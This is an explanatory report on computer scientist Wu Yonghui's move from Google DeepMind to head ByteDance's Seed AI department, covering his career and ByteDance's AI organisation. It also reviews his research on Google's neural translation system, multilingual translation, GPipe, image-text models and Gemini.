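# Wu Yonghui's move from Google DeepMind to ByteDance Seed

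## Who Wu Yonghui is and what ByteDance Seed does

Wu Yonghui is a computer scientist who heads Seed, the department that builds AI models at the Chinese internet company ByteDance. In February 2025 he left the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, where he was a vice president of research, to lead basic research at Seed. In April 2026 the Financial Times cited his move as a leading example of researchers returning to China from American laboratories. How much his move matters depends on what he learned to do at Google and how much of ByteDance's AI work the head of Seed controls.

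### Wu's career

Wu, who signs his papers Yonghui Wu, took his first degree at Nanjing University, according to a secondary profile, Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026). The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yonghui Wu* entry, a firmer source, lists his doctorate from the University of California, Riverside, in 2008, with Stefano Lonardi as his adviser.

His thesis was about genetic linkage maps, not neural networks. These maps put markers (identifiable points in an organism's DNA) in order along a chromosome. The number of possible orders grows as the factorial of the number of markers, so no computer can try them all. In *Efficient and Accurate Construction of Genetic Linkage Maps*, Wu, Bhat and colleagues (2008) measured the distance between two markers by counting the plants in which their states differ, then joined all the markers by the tree with the smallest total distance.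 They proved that with clean data this tree is a single line that gives the correct order. With noisy data the tree has stray branches, and their program repairs it step by step.

*Accurate Construction of Consensus Genetic Maps via Integer Linear Programming*, a 2010 follow-up paper by Wu, Close and Lonardi, describes a method for merging several genetic maps into one. The method took about five minutes to combine three maps of barley, a task that had taken the most popular existing tool three months. The paper gives Wu's address as Google in Mountain View, which confirms that the Riverside graduate and the Google engineer are the same person.

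He had joined Google in September 2008 to work on ranking web search results, and from January 2015 he belonged to Google Brain, the company's deep learning team, according to Google Research's *Yonghui Wu* profile. Press accounts date his move to Google Brain slightly earlier, with Lv's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* giving 2014, but Google's date is better because it comes from his employer and includes the month. At Google Brain he worked on machine translation and later on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

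Wu's most senior roles at Google are less well documented. Lv reported that Google promoted him to vice president of research at Google DeepMind in September 2023. 陳 (2025) reported in *加速AI布局！傳字節跳動延攬谷歌高級副總吳永輝加盟 親自操刀大模型開發*, for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, that he was also a Google Fellow, a technical rank equal to vice president. Tech Buzz China dates that title to 2023. The Information, an American technology publication, described him as one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini, Google's main family of models. None of this is in doubt, but both 2023 dates come from press reports and a secondary profile.

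The day Wu started at ByteDance is also unconfirmed. Lv repeated an online rumour that it was 17 February 2025. The company confirmed his role that month when reporters asked, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* (2025), so the month is reliable. Reports of the hiring, such as South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*, usually give his time at Google as 17 years, but it was about sixteen and a half counted from September 2008.

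### How ByteDance arranges its AI work

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2012, and Liang Rubo is the company's chief executive. ByteDance became known for software that recommends news and videos. Its first AI research group, the AI Lab, started in 2016 and largely served those products. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reported in *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* that before 2023 the lab's language group had about 100 people, of whom only about ten studied large language models. The others worked on translation and on improving existing products.

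OpenAI's ChatGPT changed ByteDance's priorities, and in 2023 the company set up Seed as a separate department for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products can run on. It also set up Flow, a team that builds AI applications, most importantly the chatbot Doubao. A third unit, the cloud business Volcano Engine, sells other companies access to the models, which their programs use over the internet.

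When ByteDance released its Seed2.0 models in early 2026, it offered the strongest one to consumers in Doubao, a coding version to programmers in a tool named TRAE, and the whole series to businesses through Volcano Engine, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*. A weak model from Seed would therefore hurt both the Doubao chatbot and the Volcano Engine cloud business.

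Seed works on more than chatbots. Besides the language-model team, ByteDance Seed's *LLM* page lists teams for computing infrastructure, vision, speech, robotics, AI for science, responsible AI, and "multimodal interaction and world models", which covers systems that combine text, sound and images or that simulate physical surroundings. The department makes the video generator Seedance and the image generator Seedream, and some of its researchers predict protein structures. 雷峰网 estimated its size at about 1,000 people in December 2026, while Tech Buzz China estimated around 1,500 in June.

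Zhu Wenjia led Seed before Wu. Zhu joined ByteDance in 2015, ran its news app Toutiao, headed research and development for TikTok worldwide, and in 2023 led the creation of the company's first large language model team, as Lv reported. His experience was in recommendation systems and consumer products, where ByteDance was strong, while Wu's was in training neural networks. In February 2025 the company put Wu in charge of basic research and Zhu in charge of applying the models, with both reporting to Liang. TechNode likened Wu's new post to that of a chief scientist. Zhu has reported to Wu since October 2025. By October 2026 Chinese-language outlets were calling Wu the head of Seed, as in 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】字節跳動Seed成立安全與對齊部門，加強智能體風險防範*.

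Wu has two people above him, Liang and Zhang, because Seed reports to both, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*. Liang sets the company's goals, and for 2025 he told staff to pursue the limit of intelligence and care less about any one product's daily users. Zhang's role is less clear. From late 2023 he often met AI researchers in person, some of them still doctoral students, 雷峰网 reported, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost. The investor Xu Xin said on a podcast that Zhang gives half his time to Seed, and 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？* starts from her remark. She was urging another founder to spend less time on management, so the figure is only an impression. Still, few laboratory heads have a founder this close to their work, which makes it harder to credit Wu alone with what Seed does.

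### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

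The first and largest stage of training is pre-training. The network works through an enormous body of text, and at every position the training program compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. The measure of error, the loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the network gave to the true next token. If it gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69; if one tenth, 2.30. After each batch of text the program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this forces the network to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of them help to predict what comes next.

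The result is a base model, which can continue a text but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Seed-OSS, a set of models that Seed released openly in 2025, includes both a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The models have 36 billion parameters, and Seed pre-trained them on 12 trillion tokens, according to 鉅亨網's *字節跳動Seed模型開源！512k超長上下文視窗 重新定義AI應用極限*. Seed also released a base model trained without artificially generated instruction data, so that academics could study what such data adds.

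In a plain network, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so adding parameters increases the computing power needed. Many large models therefore use a design called mixture of experts, in which a small switching component sends each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Such a model can hold far more parameters than it uses at any one step, so two models with the same total number of parameters can differ widely in the computing power they need to train and run.

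Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Engineers usually begin by training it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. For open-ended conversation, the scorer is often a second model trained on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score attempts but no worked solutions to copy. Laboratories rely on it heavily for models that reason at length or act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks.

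Seed's departments now follow these stages closely. According to *字节Seed大重组*, an October 2026 article by 钛媒体, one department prepares pre-training data and another works on reinforcement learning. Two more handle post-training, one for office work and agents and the other, under Zhu, for conversation. The newest department covers safety and alignment, which means trying to keep a model's behaviour within what people intend and permit.

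### What the head of the laboratory decides

Wu's job is to choose research directions and make other decisions that are expensive and hard to reverse, and it involves writing little of the code. ByteDance had been slow to act on one such decision just before it hired him. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Liang later admitted to staff that ByteDance saw this was important but felt no urgency about reproducing it, because a month sooner or later seemed to make little difference. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in the same way, and drew public attention away from Doubao. 陳 reported that Liang concluded ByteDance might have developed such a model earlier had it tried from the start to be first on the major problems.

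Computing power is the scarcest resource to allocate, because chips that are training one model cannot train another at the same time. In late 2025, Seed's video researchers disagreed over the size of their next model. Zeng Yan, then in her late twenties, wanted at least 200 billion parameters, while colleagues who feared the cost and the risk of failure preferred to try 100 billion first. Wu and Zhou Chang, who led visual generation, backed the larger plan at a formal review, and Seed released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Both 雷峰网 and 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向Physical AI，获头部美元基金支持* (2026) report Wu's support, but both rely on the Chinese outlet 36Kr, so they are not independent accounts. If 36Kr's account is accurate, this is one of the few specific technical decisions that outsiders can link to Wu by name.

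A laboratory can also get more computing out of the chips it has. In a December 2026 speech, printed in full by the news site ITHome (IT之家, *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏*, 2026), Zhu said that MegaScale, Seed's 2023 training system, used more than 55% of the chips' theoretical capacity, at least 1.3 times the share that the leading open software managed at the time. These are the company's own figures, and they predate Wu, who took over a department that already had strong engineers.

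Choices about data also affect how much computing power a laboratory needs. In the same speech, Zhu passed on an industry guess that the leading American laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, perhaps half of them synthetic, meaning written by other models. To end up with 100 trillion good synthetic tokens, he said, a laboratory might have to generate 1,000 trillion and throw most of them away. Chips used for this are unavailable for training. Seed also buys data and runs its own systems for collecting it. ByteDance has ruled out distillation, a cheaper method in which a laboratory trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

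Hiring is the slowest of these methods, and ByteDance was already recruiting heavily before Wu arrived. In 2024 it began a programme called Top Seed, which offered some new doctoral graduates a million yuan a year or more, 雷峰网 reported. Seed's staff also have their own share scheme. Seed Edge, a long-term research group, dates from early 2025, around the time Wu joined. ByteDance has exempted it from the rest of the company's targets and performance reviews, hoping that researchers will take on problems that may yield nothing for years, though someone still has to decide which of those problems deserve chips.

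Wu does not always make the final decision on that point. The Straits Times' *ByteDance founder joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reports that in September 2026 Zhang was personally overseeing a new model for generating interactive three-dimensional scenes and directing computing capacity to it from across the company.

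## Google's neural translation system of 2016

In September 2015, eight months after Wu moved to Google Brain, researchers there began rebuilding Google Translate around a neural network. They expected the work to take three years, but it took thirteen and a half months, according to a workshop talk by one of them (Schuster, 2017, *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*). *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the design and tests of the system, usually called GNMT. Wu is the first of the paper's 31 authors.

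### The system it replaced

Google Translate had used phrase-based translation since 2006. When Google announced a neural replacement, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) explained that a phrase-based system breaks a sentence into words and short phrases and translates them largely independently. Engineers tuned the system's many components more or less separately, and the output often read like fragments. Schuster showed a passage about a leopard on Kilimanjaro that had been translated from English into Japanese and back. The old system ended it with "there is no that nobody explained", while the neural system produced "No one can explain what the leopard was seeking at that altitude."

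By 2014, researchers knew that a single neural network could learn translation from pairs of sentences. An encoder turned the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from them. The earliest versions passed the whole sentence through one internal state of fixed size, so they translated long sentences badly. Attention, a technique also from 2014, removed this limit, and neural systems matched phrase-based ones on public test sets of modest size.

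Neural translation systems were still unfit for a public service. Google's early version took ten seconds to translate a sentence, according to Schuster. The systems worked from a fixed list of words, which could not cover every name, number and rare term. Researchers had tried copying unknown words from the source text, but Wu and colleagues found this unreliable at scale, and it did not work for names that had to be respelled in another alphabet. Neural systems also sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated.

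### How the network translates

GNMT is a recurrent network: it processes a sentence one token at a time and updates a running state at each step. Its building block is the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which keeps a memory cell alongside its output. The cell changes at each step according to

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · i′ₜ,

where cₜ is the memory after token t, i′ₜ is the new information, and fₜ and iₜ are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. A value of fₜ near 1 preserves the old memory, which is how a subject at the start of a sentence can still affect a verb near the end.

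The encoder and decoder each have eight stacked LSTM layers. The bottom encoder layer processes the source sentence in both directions, because the information needed to translate a word may be anywhere in the sentence. The decoder then generates the translation token by token.

Networks with more LSTM layers translate better but are harder to train. Plain stacks worked well with up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly with more than eight, because the error signal used to adjust the parameters fades or explodes as it travels back through the layers. Wu's team therefore added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output before passing the sum to the next layer. The layer then has to learn only a correction to its input, and the error signal has a direct path back through the stack.

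Attention links the encoder and decoder. Before the decoder writes each token, a small network scores every position in the source sentence. The system converts these scores into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the encoder's outputs. When writing the French for "cat", for instance, the decoder can draw mostly on the encoder's output for "cat".

The team used word pieces to handle rare words. A program chooses a vocabulary, usually of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces, that splits the training text into as few pieces as possible. Common words stay whole, while "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud", and the system can build words that were not in its training text. Both languages share one vocabulary, so a name splits the same way in each and is easier to copy. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its short word sequences match a human reference. On English to French, word pieces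 scored 38.95, whole words 37.90 and single characters 38.01, but single characters took five times as long as word pieces.

### Making it fast enough

Google trained the model on 96 graphics processors (GPUs), in twelve groups of eight. Each group held a full copy of the model and worked on its own batches of sentences. All twelve updated one shared set of parameters without waiting for each other. Within a group, the layers were on different GPUs, so a layer could start on the first words of a sentence while the layer below was still processing later ones.

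The network's layers ran on separate chips, which limited its design. A layer that reads in both directions must finish the whole sentence before the next layer can begin, so the team used only one. They computed attention from the bottom decoder layer because using the top one would have left the other chips idle. A basic English-French model took about six days to train.

Users of a public translation service wait for each answer, so the team sped up translation by replacing most of the decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. They stored each row of parameters as 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, scaled by the largest value in the row. If that value is 0.5, a parameter of 0.1 becomes 0.1/0.5 × 127 = 25.4, which rounds to 25. Rounding errors can build up over many steps and layers, so during training the team kept the running totals within a range that gradually narrowed from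 ±8 to ±1. They stored those totals at 16 bits during translation.

The integers suited the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google had designed for neural networks. A machine with one TPU translated a test set of 6,003 sentences in 384 seconds. The same machine took 1,322 seconds on its ordinary processors and 3,028 on a GPU, and the BLEU scores differed by at most 0.01. Schuster credited better algorithms and the TPU with cutting the time per sentence from ten seconds to 0.2 in two months.

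### Choosing between candidate translations

At each step the decoder could continue in many ways. GNMT uses beam search, which keeps a small set of promising partial translations, typically eight to twelve, extends each one and discards the weakest. Ranking them by probability alone favours short translations, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The team ranked them by this score instead:

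s(Y, X) = log P(Y|X) / lp(Y) + cp(X; Y)

lp(Y) = (5 + |Y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

cp(X; Y) = β Σᵢ log( min( Σⱼ pᵢⱼ , 1 ) )

X is the source sentence, Y is a candidate translation and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. P(Y|X) is the probability the model assigns to Y as a translation of X. The divisor lp(Y) is the length normalisation, and cp(X; Y) is the coverage penalty, in which pᵢⱼ is the attention weight on source token i while the decoder writes token j. The sum over j is the total attention that source token i receives, and the sum over i covers every source token. The constants α and β set the strength of the two corrections. When both are zero, the score depends only on P(Y|X). The team normally used 0.2 for each.

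In an invented example, "The cat slept on the mat" could be translated as "Le chat a dormi", which omits the mat, or "Le chat a dormi sur le tapis", which is complete. If each word is one token and the model gives the translations log-probabilities of −4.0 and −4.1, or about 1.8% and 1.7%, the incomplete one ranks higher on probability alone. With α = 0.2, the divisor is (9/6)^0.2 = 1.084 for the four-word translation and (12/6)^0.2 = 1.149 for the seven-word one. The scores become −3.69 and −3.57, so the complete translation ranks higher.

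The coverage penalty widens the gap. Suppose that, for the short candidate, "The" and "cat" each receive total attention of 0.9, "slept" receives 1.9, and the last three words receive 0.1 each. The penalty is 0.2 × (2 log 0.9 + 3 log 0.1) = −1.42, which lowers the short candidate's score to −5.11. The complete translation's penalty is zero if every source word receives total attention of at least 1.

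Both corrections need careful tuning. On English-French development data, setting α and β to 0.2 raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, but setting both to 1 lowered it to 27.2.

### Benchmark scores and reinforcement learning

The public tests used news sentences from 2014. The training sets held 36 million sentence pairs for English to French and 5 million for English to German. The ensemble combined the predictions of eight separately trained models.

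| System | English to French (BLEU) | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| GNMT, single model | 38.95 | 24.61 |
| GNMT, single model with reinforcement learning | 39.92 | 24.60 |
| GNMT, ensemble | 40.35 | 26.20 |
| GNMT, ensemble with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 26.30 |

GNMT clearly beat the phrase-based systems, but its lead over other neural systems was smaller. The best earlier neural system had reached 39.2 in French with a single model and 40.4 with an ensemble, though it relied on a separate tool to match words between the languages. Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh told the translation-industry news site Slator that his group's 2016 entry scored 26.6 on the German test, above GNMT's 26.3. His group hadn't published that figure, and Schuster replied that he knew of no better published results.

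The team used reinforcement learning because ordinary training works token by token, while users care about the whole sentence. They had the trained model generate 15 translations of a sentence and rewarded those that scored above the average. To score a translation, they counted the runs of one to four tokens that it shared with the reference translation, divided that count by the total number of such runs in each, and took the smaller result. Reinforcement learning added nearly a point of BLEU in French and nothing in German.

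Human raters saw no improvement from reinforcement learning, even in French. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The ensemble averaged 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, compared with 3.87 for the phrase-based system and 4.82 for human translators. The sample and the BLEU gain were both small, so the raters could have missed a slight improvement. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the model had got better at matching reference translations without translating any better. Wu's team left reinforcement learning out of their tests on Google's own data. More than a year later, Schuster reported that they were still running reinforcement learning experiments and that "Humans see no difference in the results".

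### What the 60% figure measures

The claim that drew the most attention was that GNMT cut translation errors by an average of 60% compared with Google's phrase-based system. It came from another set of ratings, with 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six language directions. Raters scored the old system's translation, GNMT's and a human's side by side, but did not count errors. Schuster confirmed to Slator that the percentage measures how much GNMT narrowed the gap between the old system's average rating and the human translators'. For English to French, that is (5.295 − 4.932) / (5.496 − 4.932), or 64%.

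| Direction | Phrase-based | GNMT | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
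| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

The published percentages average 69%, so 60% was a cautious summary. But the percentages depend heavily on the measure used. The last column, calculated from the same ratings, measures progress towards a perfect score instead, and by that measure the gain is between a quarter and a half. GNMT improved in every translation direction on either measure, but the ratings can't show that six out of ten mistakes had disappeared.

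The results also do not show that the system generally translated as well as a person. Wu and colleagues described the test sentences as relatively simple and isolated, and left longer texts and harder cases to future work. They also warned that raters did not always fully understand the sentences. In one example from the French test, raters gave a perfect 6 to a phrase-based translation that had grammatical mistakes and changed the meaning.

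Average ratings can also hide serious errors in fluent sentences. One English sentence described recent events that had "unnerved" foreign investors, but in GNMT's French translation the events had attracted them. Le and Schuster acknowledged that the system still dropped words, mistranslated names and ignored the surrounding paragraph. Sennrich objected that the paper's subtitle, "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation", raised false expectations, and on this evidence he was right.

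### From paper to product

When the paper came out on 27 September 2016, GNMT was handling all of Google Translate's Chinese-to-English traffic on the web and in its mobile app, about 18 million translations a day. In November, Google's *Found in translation* announced GNMT's extension to translation between English and eight other languages, which together made up more than 35% of the service's queries. Businesses could use it through Google's cloud from the same day. By August 2017, the team had launched it for 97 languages. Schuster said the service had over a billion monthly users and translated 140 billion words a day.

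Schuster also reported that daily English-Korean translations on Android had risen 75% in six months. He offered this as a sign that users care about quality, though without a comparison group it's hard to know how much of the rise came from better translations. Other Google teams, including the search and voice assistant teams, adopted the same code for tasks such as summarising text and answering questions.

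Sennrich told Slator that the paper was "not a scientific breakthrough" and built heavily on other groups' research. Its references support this. LSTMs dated from 1997, word pieces came from a 2012 system for Japanese and Korean voice search, and other researchers had introduced attention, residual connections and the coverage penalty. The achievement was making these parts work together on data sets hundreds of times larger than the public ones, at a speed users would accept. Schuster said that some of the improvements, such as data cleaning and new test sets, were "boring to do" but necessary.

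This is the best-documented case of Wu helping to turn research into a product, which is closer to the job ByteDance later gave him than a theoretical discovery would be. His own contribution is harder to establish. Wu is listed as first author, which suggests a leading role, but the paper does not specify individual contributions, and its acknowledgements include the whole of the Google Brain and Google Translate teams. His later work at Google, from multilingual translation to large language models, provides more evidence for judging him.

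GNMT's architecture soon lost its lead. In May 2017 *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) reported higher scores than GNMT's on both public benchmarks, using a network without recurrence. A month later *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It relies on attention alone, so training can process all the words of a sentence at once, whereas a recurrent network must take them in order. A single Transformer scored 41.8 in French and 28.4 in German, above GNMT's ensembles, and the French result took about a fiftieth of the computation used by GNMT's ensemble. The Transformer kept GNMT's word pieces for French and its length normalisation. One of the paper's eight authors, Łukasz Kaiser, had also worked on GNMT.

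Wu later co-authored *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which combined techniques from the older and newer designs. Google had replaced the original GNMT by June 2020, according to *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020). The new models paired a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder, because the Transformer's decoder was slower and not significantly better. Together with better training data and methods, the new models raised BLEU by an average of five points across more than 100 languages.

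## Wu's later work at Google, from multilingual models to Gemini

Besides translation, Wu's Google Brain papers from 2016 to 2022 cover language models, ways of splitting very large networks across chips, and models that combine images with text. Searches for these papers also return work by another Yonghui Wu, who works on medical language models at the University of Florida. The papers by ByteDance's Wu can be identified by their Google affiliation or email address.

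### A language model before the Transformer

In February 2016, seven months before the GNMT paper, Wu and four co-authors tested how well recurrent networks could predict the next word of ordinary text. Their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals et al., 2016), used a public benchmark of about 0.8 billion words with a vocabulary of nearly 800,000.

The usual measure for this task is perplexity, defined as e^L, where L is the average loss per word. A perplexity of 30 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The team's best single model cut the record from 51.3 to 30.0 with a twentieth of the parameters, and an ensemble reached 23.7.

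The large vocabulary made training slow, because the network had to score every word in it to calculate the probability of any one word. The team therefore scored only the correct word and a random sample of others during training. They also tried calculating each word's representation from its letters instead of storing it. This saved parameters, but the network then confused words with similar spellings and different meanings, so they added a small correction for each word.

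The benchmark's sentences were in random order, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could follow an argument through a long document. But the model was trained on the same task that today's large language models learn in pre-training. Two of Wu's co-authors became central to the development of those models. Noam Shazeer helped invent the Transformer the following year, and Oriol Vinyals later became one of Gemini's two overall technical leads.

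### One model for many languages

Google Translate handled more than 100 languages, so covering every pair and direction separately would have required about 10,000 models. Even translating everything through English would have required over 200. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) presented a simple alternative. The team put a marker at the start of each source sentence to name the target language, mixed the training data for several language pairs, and left the GNMT network almost unchanged.

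A single model could then translate between two languages that were never paired in its training data. After training on English with Portuguese and English with Spanish, in both directions, it translated Portuguese directly into Spanish with a BLEU score of 24.75. Translating through English still scored higher, at 30.91 with neural models and 28.99 with the older phrase-based system. From Spanish to Japanese, direct translation scored 9.14 and translation through English scored 18.00.

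The ability was more useful as a starting point. Training on a small amount of real Portuguese-Spanish data raised the score to 31.77, slightly above the 31.50 of a dedicated model trained on roughly ten times as much data.

The bigger practical gain was in efficiency. One model with 650 million parameters covered 12 language pairs that had previously needed 12 models with 3 billion parameters in total. Its BLEU scores were 2.5% lower on average, and it needed about a twelfth of the computing power to train. Google was already using a multilingual model in its service when the paper came out.

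Johnson and colleagues also looked for signs that the network represented meaning independently of language. In a model for English, Japanese and Korean, the internal states for sentences with the same meaning clustered together, whatever the language. In the Portuguese-Spanish results, however, many of the direct translations formed a separate cluster, and those tended to score worse.

### How GPipe splits a network across processors

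A network too large for one chip's memory has to run on several. The GNMT team had adapted their network's design to the eight chips it ran on. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) described a software library that can split any network across chips if its layers run in sequence.

GPipe divides a model's layers into K consecutive groups that need roughly equal computation and puts each group on its own processor. It also splits each batch of training examples into M smaller "micro-batches". The user chooses K and M. When the first processor finishes the first micro-batch, it passes the results to the second processor and starts on the next micro-batch. Without this split, only one processor would work at a time while the others waited for its results.

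Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. In this pass, the micro-batches go through the processors in reverse order. Each processor adds up the changes from all M micro-batches and updates its parameters once, at the end of the batch, so splitting the model over more processors does not alter the updates.

Some waiting remains. Suppose that every processor takes one time step per micro-batch. Each has M steps of work, but the last processor cannot start until K − 1 steps have passed, so the whole pass takes M + K − 1 steps. The share of time that a processor sits idle is

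idle share = (K − 1) / (M + K − 1).

With four processors and four micro-batches, the idle share is 3/7, or 43%. With 32 micro-batches it falls to 3/35, or 8.6%. A laboratory with 1,000 processors in groups of four would get the work of about 571 processors with four micro-batches and 914 with 32, for the same spending on chips and buildings.

The problem grows with the model, because a larger model needs more processors. With 32 processors and 32 micro-batches, each processor is idle for 31/63 of the time, or about 49%. M therefore has to rise with K, but a batch of 128 examples can't be split into more than 128 micro-batches. Huang and colleagues found the idle time negligible once M was at least four times K. The formula still gives almost 20% at that ratio when K is large, but processors can use part of the idle time for other work.

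That other work comes from GPipe's method of saving memory. The backward pass needs the outputs of every layer, and storing them all takes memory proportional to N × L, for N examples and L layers. GPipe stores only the outputs at the boundaries between processors and recalculates the rest when it needs them. Peak memory on each processor then grows in proportion to

N + (L/K) × (N/M).

For 128 examples, 48 layers, four processors and 32 micro-batches, the first expression gives 6,144 and the second gives 128 + 12 × 4 = 176, about 35 times less before constant factors. This saving requires repeating some computation. *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) points out that chips running GPipe spend some of their busy time on this repeated work, and that each layer must still fit on one chip.

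The measured speeds follow the formula only loosely. On four processors, a 48-layer Transformer ran three times as fast with four micro-batches as with one, but going from four to 32 added only 6%, where the formula predicts 60%. The team changed the batch size when memory ran short, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of micro-batches. Uneven layers also reduced the speedup from adding processors. With 32 micro-batches, going from two processors to eight made the Transformer 3.5 times as fast, but an image network with unequal layers only 2.9 times as fast.

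With 128 partitions, GPipe could fit a Transformer of 83.9 billion parameters in memory, 298 times the size of the largest that fit on one processor without it. This was a test of memory, and the team did not train such a model to completion. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to translate 102 languages into English, and it beat separate two-language models on 100 language pairs. The gains became smaller as the model grew from 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters. *torchgpipe* (2020) rebuilt the method for PyTorch, a programming framework from outside Google.

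### Models that join images and text

In 2022 Wu co-authored two papers that applied the methods of language modelling to pictures. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, trained one model to do two jobs. It learned to match images with their descriptions, by giving true pairs similar numerical representations and mismatched pairs different ones. It also learned to write the description token by token. The training loss is a weighted sum of the errors on the two jobs:

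L = λ₁ × L(matching) + λ₂ × L(captioning).

Matching requires a representation of the text alone, while captioning depends on the image. The team therefore designed the text half of the model so that its lower layers processed only the text and its upper layers processed the image as well. This allowed a single pass through the network to serve both tasks.

CoCa, with 2.1 billion parameters, set a record of 91.0% on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, after further training on the test's own examples. Without that further training, it scored 86.3%. This score is impressive but does not show that the model could recognise things without labelled examples, because its training data included another large collection of labelled images. In 2025, *GRR-CoCa* updated the design with components from newer language models.

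The other paper, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022), presented Parti, which treats generating an image from text as a kind of translation. One network learns a vocabulary of 8,192 visual tokens and represents a small image as a 32 × 32 grid of them. A Transformer generates those 1,024 tokens in order from the description, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

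Rival systems such as DALL-E 2 and Imagen used diffusion, which does not need such tokens. Yu and colleagues used tokens so that they could apply what researchers had learned about enlarging language models. They trained models of four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and the images improved consistently with size. The largest model scored 7.23 on FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. This was the lowest, and therefore best, score yet for a model not trained on the test's own data. FID does not measure whether an image fits its description, so the team also wrote more than 1,600 test prompts and asked people to judge the results.

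### What Wu did on Gemini

Much of this research fed into Gemini, which Google launched in December 2023. Gemini's method of reading images drew on CoCa, among other models, and it could produce images as tokens, as Parti did. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, cites three other relevant papers, listing Wu as the last author of each. They cover PaLM 2, Google's previous flagship language model; Pathways, software that lets one program direct a whole training run; and a speech model that supplied Gemini's audio input.

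The current version of the report lists Wu as one of four "Overall Gemini App Technical Leads", with Adam Sadovsky, Quoc Le and Trevor Strohman. A footnote adds that he was "Co-Lead, Gemini Text". The Gemini app is the chatbot that Google previously called Bard. Wu's title is narrower than that of Jeffrey Dean and Vinyals, the two overall technical leads, whose role *Gemini* defines as responsibility for the technical direction of the whole effort.

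The press description of Wu as a "core contributor" comes from the paper on the next version, Gemini 1.5, which 陳 reported lists him under that heading. In the first Gemini report, the term means someone with a significant impact throughout the project, and it covers hundreds of people who did not lead a team, so on its own it understates his position in 2023. The Information described him as one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini, which is closer to Google's own record.

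### Why credit is hard to assign

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work and the last author has usually supervised it. Wu's places vary:

| Paper | Wu's place | Other marks |
|---|---|---|
| Jozefowicz and colleagues, language modelling | Last of 5 | |
| Johnson and colleagues, multilingual translation | Fifth of 12 | |
| Huang and colleagues, GPipe | Tenth of 11 | |
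| Yu and colleagues, CoCa | Last of 6 | The first two authors share equal credit |
| Yu and colleagues, Parti | Last of 17 | Equal contribution with the first author; one of three contacts |

Parti is the best evidence of a large personal contribution, since the paper marks Wu as an equal contributor with its first author, Jiahui Yu. For CoCa, his position as last author suggests supervision, but readers can't tell whether he shaped the design or mainly ran the group. Last authorship isn't a reliable sign of supervision either, since Wu was already a last author in February 2016, barely a year after joining Google Brain, and was first author on GNMT seven months later. GPipe and the multilingual paper show only that he took part.

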